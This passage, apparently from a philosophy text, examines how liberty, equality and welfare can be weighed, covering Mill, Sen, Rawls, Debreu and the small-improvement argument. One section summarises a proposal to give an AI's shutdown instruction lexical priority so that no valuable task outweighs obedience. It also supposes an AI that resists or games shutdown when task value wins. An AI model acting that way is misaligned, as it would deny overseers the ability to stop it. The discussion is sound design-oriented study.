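Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can say that blinding people would be much worse overall. Parfit answered in 2012 that this isn't enough, because a moral theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in an outcome's favour. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, instead rejects the assumption that an outcome can be better in some way only if it is better for someone. For instance, many people think it is bad if the wicked flourish while the good suffer, and would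 see some improvement if the wicked lost their good fortune, even if nobody gained. Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic, object to inequality only when it results from unjust treatment, so they need not see anything good in a misfortune that makes people equal.

The objection is a problem for telic egalitarians but not for prioritarians, who see no value in a loss that benefits nobody. If Temkin is right about the wicked, telic egalitarians can resist the objection, and equality may have some value that no measure of welfare captures.

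They would then have to decide how much. Parfit asks them to compare a society in which everyone has a welfare of 150 with one in which half have 200 and the other half have some lower number, N. How high must N be for the unequal society to be better? Parfit expects them to find this hard to answer for some range of numbers, such as 120 to 150, and says that they have "no principled way" to weigh equality against utility. A utilitarian can answer that N must be more than 100. Prioritarians can also calculate an answer, but it is 112.5 if they add up logarithms of welfare and 120 if they use reciprocals.

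## Can the case for liberty be reduced to welfare?

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill tried to defend liberty on welfare grounds alone. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others", and never just for that person's own good. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Mill declined to appeal to any right that did not rest on utility, so he had to show that people's lives go better when the state follows this principle than when it tries to stop them from harming themselves.

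### Mill's argument

Mill thought people usually know their own interests best, because they care more about their own lives than anyone else does and know more about their own feelings and circumstances. An official has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit a particular person. Mill concluded that when the public interferes with someone's private conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

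Mill also thought that people learn from one another's "experiments of living". Nobody knows in advance all the good ways to live. When a few people try something unusual, others can copy it if it works and avoid it if it doesn't.

Finally, making choices develops people's abilities. Mill compared judgement and self-control to muscles, which strengthen only with use. He argued that people who let others plan their lives need no ability except ape-like imitation.

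Mill applied some of this to schools. He wanted the state to make sure every child got an education, but he feared a general state education would make people alike, so he thought state schools should be, at most, one experiment among many. He would probably have opposed a ban on private schools, though not because parents have a right to do as they like. A child's schooling affects someone other than the parent, and Mill complained that people talked as if a man's children were literally part of him.

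All three reasons depend on facts. We could study whether people choose better for themselves than officials would, whether others learn from their experiments, and whether practice improves their judgement. The last reason also requires a value judgement about how much a well-developed mind adds to a life. Mill accepted that different facts can justify different treatment. He did not apply the harm principle to children, and he would let a bystander grab a man about to step onto a bridge he did not know was unsafe.

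### What if an AI knows better?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, discusses "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and recommend what to choose. For example, someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds, and get a short list. Sunstein thinks AI could make such engines much better, and that the law might authorize or require them.

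Some of his evidence supports Mill. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are meant to help, and the average person in a large sample would pay about $1 not to see them. Some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. These measures treat everyone alike, as Mill expected officials to do.

But an AI could treat people individually. It also need not share their present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effects. A buyer might reject a car that costs $800 more today and saves $8,000 over ten years, and an AI that knew her driving habits could point out the mistake. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein says Mill's case for free choice rests partly on what choosers know. He thinks AI can help people choose well while leaving them free to choose. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies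 that such an AI's "greatest danger is that it works", because an AI that knows better than the chooser removes the reason for deferring to her.

It removes only one of Mill's reasons, and only partly. If the AI knows which car is better, it can tell her. Forcing her to buy it improves on good advice only if she would ignore the advice. She might, just as people with present bias often know that they should save more and still don't. According to Sunstein's *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), some scholars think such findings undermine the harm principle and strengthen the case for mandates and bans.

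Mill's other reasons hold up better. If nearly everyone follows an AI's recommendations, fewer people will try lives that it rates poorly, leaving less evidence about whether those ratings are right. People who always accept its advice will also get less practice in choosing. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) describes a dilemma in which people without AI help may find their decisions overwhelming, while people with it may lose autonomy to whoever frames their options.

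Utilitarians would weigh these effects against each other. Suppose Ann would choose a career worth 70 to her, and an AI would pick one worth 75. If choosing for herself improves her judgement by an amount worth 4 and gives other people information worth 3, her own choice is better, because it produces 77 in total. If the AI's pick is worth 80, the AI's choice is better. Mill's reasons therefore give liberty a finite value, which the benefit of letting a good enough predictor choose could outweigh.

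Someone could avoid this result by counting self-direction as a large part of welfare. Mill left room for this when he said he meant utility "in the largest sense". But, as with equal standing, we would then have to decide how large a part it is.

Welfare is also harder to predict than choices. Sunstein asked ChatGPT which large dog he should get for his suburban house, and found that the list almost perfectly matched his tastes. The match is evidence about his taste in dogs, but not about how well his life would go with a Rottweiler. Designers who train an AI to predict welfare need a way to measure it, and people's choices and reported happiness are both imperfect measures. The designers may also have aims other than users' welfare. Sunstein warns that a choice engine for pensions could steer workers into plans with high fees.

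### Firm rights and officials who make mistakes

Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows the rules that have the best consequences. They can defend a firm right even if breaking it would sometimes increase welfare, because officials with the power to make exceptions will also make harmful ones.

Suppose officials consider overriding people's choices in 1,000 cases. In 100 of them, an override would raise welfare by 10, and in the other 900 it would lower welfare by 5. If the officials judge 80% of each group correctly, they make 80 good overrides and 180 bad ones. The gain is 800 and the loss is 900, so forbidding all overrides would leave welfare higher.

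R. M. Hare, an English utilitarian, drew a similar distinction between two levels of moral thinking, as Taggart (2016) explains in *Fairness Versus Welfare*. At the critical level, people work out which option has the best consequences. At the intuitive level, they follow principles they have learned, such as the principle that it is wrong to push someone off a bridge to save five others. People who calculate the consequences every time may do worse by utilitarian standards than people who follow good principles.

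This defence also depends on how often officials are wrong. If an AI helped them judge 95% of each group correctly, they would make 95 good overrides and 45 bad ones, for a gain of 950 and a loss of 225. The best rule would then let them override people's choices on the AI's advice, unless the power caused other harms, such as fear or abuse.

Many liberals think this defence protects liberty for the wrong reason. Bernard Williams imagined a large majority so prejudiced that they dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them. If the majority is big enough, a utilitarian calculation may favour removing the minority. Hare thought such cases too fanciful to test a moral theory, since he believed no real bigots have such intense desires. Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that the bigots don't need intense desires if there are enough of them.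 If removal takes 10,000 units of welfare from each victim and gives one to each bigot, it increases total welfare when there are at least 10,001 bigots per victim.

A rule utilitarian could still forbid removals because governments will usually misjudge them. But this makes the minority's safety depend on the government's incompetence. Chang thinks rights are valuable because they hold even against officials who correctly maximize welfare.

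Some utilitarians leave the bigots' pleasure out of the sum. Ronald Dworkin proposed ignoring "external" preferences, which concern what other people do or get, and the economist John Harsanyi excluded antisocial ones. This protects the minority, but it departs from welfarism in the usual sense, because the source of people's welfare then matters as well as the amount. In an example from Amartya Sen, a poor man could gain the same amount of welfare from a tax on a rich man or from being allowed to torture him. If the rich man's loss of welfare is also the same either way, a welfarist must rank the two outcomes equally.

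### Two readers and one book

Sen found that even a tiny amount of liberty can conflict with a principle that most welfarists accept. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen began with choices that seem to be nobody else's business, such as whether to have pink walls or sleep on one's belly. He then showed that no method of ranking options can meet all of these conditions:

- **Minimal liberty:** At least two people each have some pair of options, differing only in a personal matter, that society ranks as they do.
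- **Unanimity:** If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle.
- **No cycles:** Society never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.
- **Any preferences:** The method works whatever people happen to want.

Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would hate to read it but would hate even more to think of Lewd enjoying it. Lewd would like to read it but would get even more pleasure from Prude's embarrassment at reading it.

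| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

The conflict takes three comparisons:

1. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so his preference decides. "Lewd reads" ranks higher.
2. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does, so his preference decides. "Nobody reads" ranks higher.
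3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity "Prude reads" ranks higher.

Whichever option society picks, another ranks above it. No scalar objective can reproduce this ranking, because a number cannot be higher than itself.

The rights need not concern the same book, or overlap at all. Suppose Ann's preference decides between A and B, and Bob's decides between C and D. From best to worst, Ann ranks the options D, A, B, C, and Bob ranks them B, C, D, A. Ann's right puts A above B, and Bob's puts C above D. Both prefer B to C and D to A. So A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

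The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to, and both would prefer the outcome. If liberals respect contracts between adults, they seem to have little reason to forbid this one. The political philosopher Brian Barry similarly held that liberal rights protect people from unwanted interference but do not stop them from using those rights in trade.

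Sen replied that Lewd might not be able to check whether Prude was really reading. He also thought that either man might refuse to trade on the principle that people should read what they like. Chang answers that a man who refuses on principle does not, all things considered, prefer the trade, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. This works if "prefer" means "would choose". But Sen also had happiness in mind, and both men might be happier if they traded. A welfarist who identifies welfare with happiness would then have to say that Lewd's refusal makes things worse, while a liberal could think that Lewd is entitled to refuse.

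The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people exercise their rights first, and society then ranks only the options that remain. Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, which leaves society with nothing to rank. This avoids the cycle, but it puts rights ahead of unanimous preference.

### Can everyone lose when liberty counts separately?

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2001) extended this kind of conflict from personal rights to every value other than welfare, in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They considered functions that give each possible state of the world a single score. A function is non-welfarist if it can give two states different scores even though each person's welfare is the same in both. They proved that any non-welfarist function that is continuous in some good everyone wants more of will sometimes rank one state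 above another even though everyone prefers the second.

For example, suppose the state could either leave Prude and Lewd free to read the novel, or ban it and compensate them. Each man's welfare would be 50 either way, counting all the effects of that freedom on his welfare. Our score is total welfare plus 6 points if people are free to read, so freedom scores 106 and the ban scores 100. If the state raised the compensation enough to bring each man's welfare under the ban to 51, the ban would score 102. Freedom would still score higher, although both men would be better off under the ban.

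The general proof has the same structure. Write F for the score:

1. Since F is non-welfarist, there are states *x* and *y* in which everyone has the same welfare but F(*x*) > F(*y*).
2. Change *y* into *z* by giving everyone a little more of the good. Everyone is now better off in *z* than in *y*, and so better off than in *x*.
3. Since F is continuous, a small enough gift changes the score as little as we like. So we can choose *z* with F(*z*) < F(*x*).
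4. F therefore ranks *x* above *z*, although everyone prefers *z*.

Howard Chang avoids the theorem by dropping its continuity assumption, which rules out sudden jumps in the score. He would let liberty and fairness decide only when people's preferences conflict, and let unanimous preference win otherwise. Prude and Lewd would get the ban with the payment because both prefer it, but the state could not make either of them worse off by banning his reading just because the other disliked it.

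In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell objected that Chang's approach gives fairness almost no weight, because a gain of a billionth of a cent for everyone would outweigh any amount of unfairness. Suppose a ban leaves Lewd one penny better off and everyone else much better off. Chang's approach favors the ban, but if we take two pennies from Lewd, leaving him a penny worse off, fairness may forbid the ban. Chang answers that taking the pennies makes a moral difference, because Lewd must now make a sacrifice to satisfy other people. He adds that two pennies can also change a utilitarian's verdict. That is true, but only if the options were nearly tied, whereas on Chang's approach the ban could go from clearly permissible to clearly wrong. Someone who thinks of a right as a veto may find this acceptable, since a veto needs some threshold at which it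 applies.

In a 2003 comment on the theorem, Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang accepted the proof but pointed out that it concerns one society with one set of individual utility functions. Many theorists call a method welfarist only if it applies the same formula to every possible set of utility functions. For example, a method might add up welfare in one country but give priority to the worse off in another, because the rich there got their money by conquest. Within each country, the ranking depends only on welfare and respects unanimity. But how the rich got their money determines which formula is used, so the method as a whole is not welfarist in this stricter sense.

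Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but said this was irrelevant to their purpose. People who believe in fairness want it to affect decisions within their own society, and the theorem applies to those decisions. Their reply seems right for liberty too. Someone who opposes censorship for its own sake thinks it makes her own country worse, even if nobody's welfare changes.

She can instead deny that unanimous preference always wins. Sen drew this lesson from his paradox, and Larry Temkin similarly replies to the levelling-down objection that an outcome can be better in some way without being better for anyone. Taggart concludes that the theorem gives no independent reason to accept welfarism. Someone who values liberty apart from its effects on welfare may already believe that a small gain for everyone can be too little to justify losing it. The theorem makes clear that, if she believes this,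 she might have to tell Prude and Lewd to keep a freedom that both would gladly trade away.

She can reduce this loss by letting them sell the right. Even when a holder can waive his right, other people can't waive it for him. If the state calculates that both men would prefer the ban and imposes it without asking, it has satisfied their preferences without getting their consent. That would be true even if an AI predicted those preferences perfectly. In a country of millions, some people will almost always object. Kaplow and Shavell accept that unanimity may not directly settle most real policy choices, and it would not settle whether to ban private schools.

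## Can one value be ranked strictly above the others?

Someone who refuses to reduce liberty and equality to welfare can still avoid weighing them by ranking one value strictly first. Under this ranking, called lexical priority, any gain in a higher value outranks every gain in a lower one, and the lower value matters only when options tie on the higher one. Dictionaries order words the same way, putting "azure" before "baby" because of the first letter, whatever letters follow. John Rawls built his theory of justice around such an order.

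### Rawls's order

Rawls wanted an alternative to what he called intuitionism, the view that there are several first principles of justice and no rule for weighing them. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition) illustrates this view with a graph that has total satisfaction on one axis and equality on the other. Each curve joins arrangements that a person thinks equally just, and its slope is her exchange rate between the two principles. As equality falls, she will probably want larger gains in satisfaction to accept each further fall. Someone else can accept the same principles and draw different curves, and an intuitionist has no rule for deciding whose are right. Rawls thought intuitionism might be true, but he said that a theory without weights is only "half a conception" of justice.

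Rawls's own theory has two principles, and Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2015) reproduces the book's final wording of them. The first gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that all can share. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged and are attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity. As Whitfield (2009) explains in *The Priority of Liberty*, basic liberties come first, then fair opportunity, then the gap between rich and poor.

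Suppose a country has three options (the figures are hypothetical):

| Option | Basic liberties | Fair opportunity (0–10) | Income of the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Equal for all | 6 | £20,000 |
| B | Equal for all | 7 | £15,000 |
| C | The poorest cannot vote | 9 | £30,000 |

Rawls would rule out C first, because it denies some people a basic liberty. He would then choose B over A, because it offers fairer opportunity. He never has to say how many pounds a vote or a point of opportunity is worth.

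Rawls gave priority to certain basic liberties, not to liberty in general. *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (Rawls 1981) lists them as freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that make up the rule of law. In his view, a government may limit one of these only for the sake of another. It may not, for example, take away a group's votes to stop it from blocking policies that the economy needs, even if its members would share in the growth.

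This priority does not hold everywhere. In 1971 Rawls thought a society could deny equal liberty if that was necessary to reach conditions in which everyone could eventually enjoy it. By 1981 he said that the priority applies under "reasonably favorable conditions", where a society could establish these liberties and exercise them fully if it had the political will. Whether a society meets these conditions depends on its culture, its experience of running institutions and its wealth, though it need not be especially wealthy. Rawls thought it evident that the United States met them.

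The freedom to buy schooling is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties, so most parents who opposed a ban on private schools could appeal only to his general presumption against restricting people without a good reason. If a ban made opportunity fairer, that gain would outrank any loss of income to the worst off. Charedi parents have a stronger case, because a ban might violate their liberty of conscience, and if it did, no gain in opportunity could justify it. Rawls would probably not have thought that a general tax on school fees violated a basic liberty just because it made religious schooling more expensive. He thought the state should guarantee religious liberty but not make it equally useful to everyone, because otherwise people whose faith required distant pilgrimages or magnificent temples could claim extra money.

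### Hart's objections

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized this order in "Rawls on Liberty and Its Priority" (1973). His first objection was that basic liberties conflict with one another. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve, as when rules of debate stop people from all talking at once and so let everyone say more. But suppose a newspaper wants to publish a politician's medical records. A law that protects her privacy reduces the editor's freedom, and it is not obvious how to work out whether protecting privacy or allowing publication leaves more liberty overall. Hart thought that legislators would have to judge how valuable the different liberties are. If so, Rawls's order avoids weighing liberty against wealth but still requires weighing liberties against each other.

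Hart also doubted that rational people would agree to the priority of liberty. Rawls imagines them choosing principles in an "original position", where they do not know their own wealth, talents, religion or aims. Some people might accept authoritarian government for a while in return for much greater prosperity. Without the priority of liberty, the worst-off person might be someone who longs to take part in politics and cares nothing for the extra wealth. With it, the worst-off might be a poor person in a society just rich enough for the priority to apply, who would gladly give up her political liberties for a higher income. Hart saw no reason why a self-interested person who might turn out to be either should be more afraid of being the one who longs for politics. He suspected that Rawls was relying on an ideal of the public-spirited citizen.

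In 1971, Rawls argued for ranking liberty first partly because further wealth matters less, compared with liberty, as a society gets richer. This is plausible, but it supports giving liberty more weight as wealth grows, not infinite weight. If a unit of liberty is worth 10 units of welfare in a poor country and 1,000 in a rich one, then 1,001 units of welfare still outweigh it in the rich country.

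### A fully adequate scheme

In the 1981 lecture, Rawls accepted that Hart had found two serious gaps. He replaced "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties with "a fully adequate scheme". A scheme is adequate if it lets citizens develop and use two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. The political liberties and freedom of thought mainly serve the first, while liberty of conscience and freedom of association mainly serve the second.

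When two liberties conflict, legislators should ask how much each matters to these powers. Rawls thought that libelling a private person contributes nothing to citizens' judgement of their institutions, so the law can forbid it. He thought the law should fully protect people who advocate revolution, but not those who incite imminent violence. He also distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. A rule about when and where people can demonstrate only regulates free speech, because it leaves the "central range" of that liberty intact, whereas a ban on certain political doctrines restricts it.

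This is a better answer than counting liberties, but legislators still have to weigh liberties against each other, because a liberty can matter more or less to the moral powers. Rawls wanted to keep the list short, warning that a longer one could bring back the unguided balancing he was trying to avoid.

He also said that nobody should try to maximize the moral powers. It is unclear what it would mean for a society to maximize both at once, and it would be "madness" to create more injustice so that people had more occasions to act justly.

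Rawls answered Hart's second objection by conceding part of it. He now said that the priority of liberty rests on a liberal idea of the person, not on rational self-interest alone. His argument works best for religion. People in the original position do not know whether their faith is in the majority. Gambling that it is would show that they did not understand what a religious conviction is.

The argument is weaker for the vote. Rawls allowed that most citizens of a large modern state care less about political liberties than about liberty of conscience, and that political liberties might be valuable largely because they protect the others. He had argued in 1971 that an unequal political status would humiliate people and damage their self-respect. Both are good reasons to value the vote very highly, but someone could accept them and still think a large enough rise in living standards would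 justify losing it for a few years.

Rawls recognized that he could not refute a critic who insists that there is always some rate of exchange between any two human interests. In that case, he wrote, "we have reached an impasse". He could only try to show that his scheme was workable and fitted the deepest convictions of a democracy.

### Why one number cannot represent the order

Sen's two readers produced a cyclic ranking, which no scalar objective could represent. A lexical order has no cycles and ranks every pair of options. But in 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no function assigning each option a single real number can represent a lexical order over two continuous quantities.

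Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof. Applied to liberty and welfare, it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is such a function, *u*. Write *u*(*a*, *w*) for the score of an option with liberty *a* and welfare *w*.
2. For every level of liberty *a*, more welfare is better, so *u*(*a*, 2) > *u*(*a*, 1). There is therefore a gap on the number line between these two scores.
3. If *b* is a higher level of liberty than *a*, then *u*(*b*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 2), because liberty comes first. The gap for *b* lies entirely above the gap for *a*, so no two gaps overlap.
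4. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning one whole number divided by another. Pick one from each. Every level of liberty now has a fraction of its own.
5. This is impossible. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a list, but not all the points on a continuous scale, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

A program can still apply the order, because doing so does not require reducing each policy to a single number. Given a list of policies, the program can find the highest liberty score, discard every policy that scores lower, and then compare the welfare scores of any that remain.

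The theorem also depends on liberty being continuous. Suppose we score liberty from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and welfare from 0 to 100. Then (1,001 × liberty) + welfare gives the lexical order, since one step of liberty adds 100.1 and welfare can add at most 100. With steps of 0.001, the weight has to be more than 100,000. A digital computer stores only finitely many values, so some finite weight would be large enough, though the computer might then round away small differences in welfare.

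### The smallest gain wins

The drawback of strict priority is that a tiny gain in the higher value outweighs a huge gain in the lower one. Suppose one policy scores 7.001 for liberty and 20 for welfare, and another scores 7.000 and 90. A lexical order that puts liberty first ranks the first policy higher. Welfare affects the ranking only when policies tie on liberty, which will rarely happen on such a fine scale.

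Rawls knew about this problem in 1971. He thought a principle could come first only if society could fully satisfy it and move on to the next. Total utility could not come first, because there is always more to gain. But a country can give every adult an equal vote and then turn to opportunity and incomes. If "fully adequate" is a test that a scheme of liberties either passes or fails, the order is much less extreme. If welfare also has a maximum and a minimum, a single number can represent this order by giving each policy that passes a bonus bigger than the widest possible gap in welfare.

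Rawls considered a similar objection to his rule about the worst off, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving better-off people a billion dollars to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He replied that real institutions do not offer such choices. That may be true of the few constitutions that people seriously debate, but a program that searches through 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a bill is more likely to find such a choice.

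Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Almost every policy slightly changes the chance that the state will jail an innocent person. If avoiding this has strict priority, and the government compares policies by their risks, it must prefer a policy that lowers the chance by even one in a billion, whatever happens to hospitals and schools. Rawls could answer that his principles apply to society's main institutions and not to the risks of each policy. But then somebody has to decide how much risk an institution may carry before it fails to secure a liberty.

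### Choosing a threshold

A less extreme view gives one value priority only past a certain point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two versions of this view, called "discontinuity", from James Griffin. In one, once people have enough of value B, even a little more of value A is worth more than any further gain in B. In the other, a large enough amount of A is worth more than any amount of B. Griffin called these cases incommensurable, along with strict priority, or "trumping", but they are not incommensurable in the more common sense, because one option is better.

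Rawls's "reasonably favorable conditions" resemble Griffin's first version, with wealth as B and liberty as A. Suppose a poor country can keep its elections and reach an average income of £8,000, or suspend them for ten years and reach £12,000. A simple threshold rule would put reaching a minimum income first, liberty second and any further income third. If the minimum is £7,000, both options reach it, so the country should keep its elections. If the minimum is £10,000, only the second option reaches it, so the country should suspend them. Rawls gives no figure for the minimum, and people who disagree about how much liberty is worth will probably disagree about it too. He would also ask whether the suspension was needed to secure liberty later.

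Thresholds can also apply to differences. To stop trivial gains in liberty from deciding everything, a government might ignore any difference of 0.1 or less. Suppose it has three policies:

| Policy | Liberty | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.16 | 10 |
| B | 7.08 | 20 |
| C | 7.00 | 30 |

B beats A because their liberty scores are close enough to count as a tie and B has more welfare. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's liberty score is 0.16 higher, which is too large a gap to count as a tie, so the government's ranking is circular.

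Rounding each liberty score to the nearest tenth before comparing can keep a strict ranking of liberty over welfare from becoming circular. But 7.04 and 7.06 then round to 7.0 and 7.1, so this difference of 0.02 outranks any amount of welfare, while the larger difference between 7.06 and 7.14 is ignored. Thresholds therefore reduce the number of cases in which a trivial gain in liberty decides the outcome, but they don't eliminate them. Making liberty steadily more valuable as it becomes scarcer would avoid such jumps, but it would bring back the exchange rates that Rawls wanted to do without.

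### Infinite weights for AI

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) proposes using lexical priority in AI systems. Real numbers are Archimedean, meaning enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than any other number. Non-Archimedean utilities break this rule. For example, we could score an option as liberty + (ε × welfare), where ε is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If liberty and welfare are themselves measured in real numbers, no gain in welfare could then make up for any loss of liberty. This does not contradict Debreu, because the scores are no longer real numbers.

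Benavoli and colleagues' proposal concerns AI shutdown, not political values. An AI should turn off when someone presses a button, should not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and should otherwise do its job well. If its designers add a finite value for obeying to the value of finishing a task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over every task. They also make the AI prefer to turn off or stay on according to the instruction. They suggest that a developer's instructions could rank above a user's in the same way.

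A strict priority seems easier to defend here than between liberty and welfare, because turning off is a definite act that an AI can complete, much as a state can give everyone a vote. But with that priority, an AI that was never certain whether someone had pressed the off button might abandon a useful task to become very slightly surer.

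## Do small improvements show that some options cannot be ranked?

Lexical orders and weighted sums both rank every pair of options. If some pairs cannot be ranked, both methods will sometimes give a wrong answer. The best-known argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. Savage, Luce and other decision theorists discussed versions of it for preferences in the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Joseph Raz later applied it to value.

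### Ten dollars more

Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. In her version of the example, Ruth Chang tests whether they are equally good by adding ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary. If the careers had been equally good, the extra money would make the musical career better than the legal one. But hardly anyone torn between the two would think that ten dollars settled the matter.

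The argument has three premises:

1. The musical career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The musical career with ten dollars more is better than the musical career without it.
3. The musical career with ten dollars more is not better than the legal career.

The two careers are therefore not equally good. Neither is better than the other (premise 1), so they are incommensurable. They might still be comparable if there is a fourth relation, such as parity.

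To get from the premises to the conclusion, we have to assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if A matches or beats B, and B matches or beats C, then A also matches or beats C. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a proof that uses this assumption twice. Write M for the musical career, M+ for the same career with ten dollars more, and L for the legal career. Suppose that M and L are equally good.

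1. M+ is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as L. By transitivity, M+ is at least as good as L.
2. But M+ is not better than L (premise 3), so L must also be at least as good as M+.
3. M is at least as good as L, and L is at least as good as M+. By transitivity, M is at least as good as M+. This contradicts premise 2.

A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is always transitive. Most people in this debate accept transitivity and argue about premises 1 and 3.

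The same argument applies to a ban on private schools. Suppose a donor promises to give every state school a piano if the ban goes ahead. The ban with pianos is better than the ban without them. But someone who could not rank the ban without pianos against the present law would probably not think that adding pianos made the ban better than the present law. If she is right, the ban without pianos and the present law are not equally good.

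Schools are a harder test case than careers, because nobody knows how much a ban would help other children. A voter may hesitate for that reason alone, and the offer of a piano doesn't reduce her uncertainty. The argument shows something about value only if we suppose that she knows all the effects of both policies and still cannot rank them.

Dorr and colleagues suspect that the argument would also rule out ordinary claims that two things are equally good. Suppose the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that she must then think the first candidate's CV would have been better than the second's if he had taught one more class. One explanation is that people often use "equally good" loosely. By a loose standard, the two careers are equally good and an extra ten dollars makes no difference. By a strict standard, ten dollars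 is an improvement, but it is not clear that neither career was already better. If this explanation is right, no single standard makes all three premises true.

### One option is better, but nobody knows which

Some philosophers think the argument rests on a confusion between what is true and what we can tell. Suppose the legal career is worth 74 points and the musical career 71, but we can only judge each to within 10 points, and a ten-dollar raise adds a hundredth of a point. We could not tell which career was better, before or after the raise. People react to Raz's example in the same way, yet premise 1 would be false here because the legal career is better.

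According to Constantinescu's *Vague Comparisons* (2016), Donald Regan argued that one of the three standard relations always holds between two suitably specified items, though we cannot always know which. On this view, the small improvement shows only that our uncertainty is larger than the improvement.

The view is plausible when the missing knowledge concerns cause and effect. It is harder to believe when we know all the effects and lack only the correct weight for liberty, because it is unclear what would make that weight 1.37 rather than 1.38. Derek Parfit thought that some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) raises a similar objection about colour. If we compare a reddish purple with a series of shades running from red to yellow, nobody can find the first shade that is not redder than the purple. Broome does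 not believe that redness could have a boundary that nobody can detect, and he thinks the same about value.

Epistemicists about vagueness do believe in such boundaries. They think losing one particular hair makes a man bald, although nobody can know which one. For them, the ignorance view and the view that "better" is vague can both be true.

### "Better" may be vague

Most people who call "better" vague think that more knowledge would not help. Constantinescu compares photographs of Gandhi and Churchill from the late 1920s. Both men were bald, but Gandhi had short, thin hair spread over his scalp, while Churchill had longer, thicker hair with empty patches. It may be neither true nor false that Churchill was balder. If Churchill lost one hair at a time, he would eventually be definitely balder than Gandhi, but no single hair seems to make the difference. Constantinescu mentions trading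 some freedom for more security as one of the hard comparisons at the start of his paper.

He also distinguishes vagueness about degree from vagueness about criteria. It can be unclear how generous someone has to be to count as nice, and also whether generosity is part of being nice at all. Similarly, people who agree that some pupils would lose their Greek lessons under a school ban may find it unclear how much this matters to the pupils' welfare, or whether it matters at all if the pupils were glad to drop Greek.

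A popular theory of vagueness, supervaluationism, makes this more exact. We can make a vague word precise in various acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if true on every sharpening, and definitely false if false on every one. The hypothetical ban changes liberty by −4, equality by +5 and welfare by +1. If equality and welfare each have a weight of 1 and liberty has a weight of *w*, the ban scores 6 − 4*w*, compared with 0 for the present law. Suppose the pianos add 0.1 to welfare, and every *w* from 1 to 2 is an acceptable sharpening of "better".

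| Weight on liberty | Ban | Ban with pianos | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | +0.1 | 3 |
| 1.8 | −1.2 | −1.1 | 1 |

It is not definitely true that the ban is better than the present law, nor that it is worse, nor that the two are equally good. The same holds for the improved ban, which adds pianos. Yet on every sharpening at least one premise of the small-improvement argument is false, so it is definitely true that the three premises are not all true. It is also definitely true that the ban is better, worse or equally good, because one of these holds on each sharpening. On this account, it is a mistake to infer "definitely, neither is better" from "neither is definitely better".

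Chang objects that hard comparisons do not feel like borderline cases of baldness. We can call a borderline bald man bald or not as we please, but when two careers are hard to compare, it still seems to matter how we resolve the question, and people who resolve it differently seem to disagree about something. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is certainly vague, and that disputes about whether a borderline career is good feel just as substantive. They also note that philosophers who believe in incomparability tend to hedge, as people often do about borderline cases. For example, Parfit writes that we "might claim" that neither option is better, and Chang supposes that we "rationally judge" it.

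### Could there be both vagueness and incommensurability?

Broome argued in 1997 that if "better" is vague, no options can be definitely incommensurable. In one of his examples, a government can preserve a rainforest or exploit it commercially. Exploitation is better if it would make an enormous amount of money, and preservation is better if exploitation would make almost nothing. Between these extremes there may be a range of sums for which neither option seems better.

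Broome calls this range hard if it is false throughout that either option is better. He calls it soft if it is neither true nor false throughout. To rule out hard ranges, he used what he named the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose there is a hard range that ends at around £8 billion (the figure is hypothetical):

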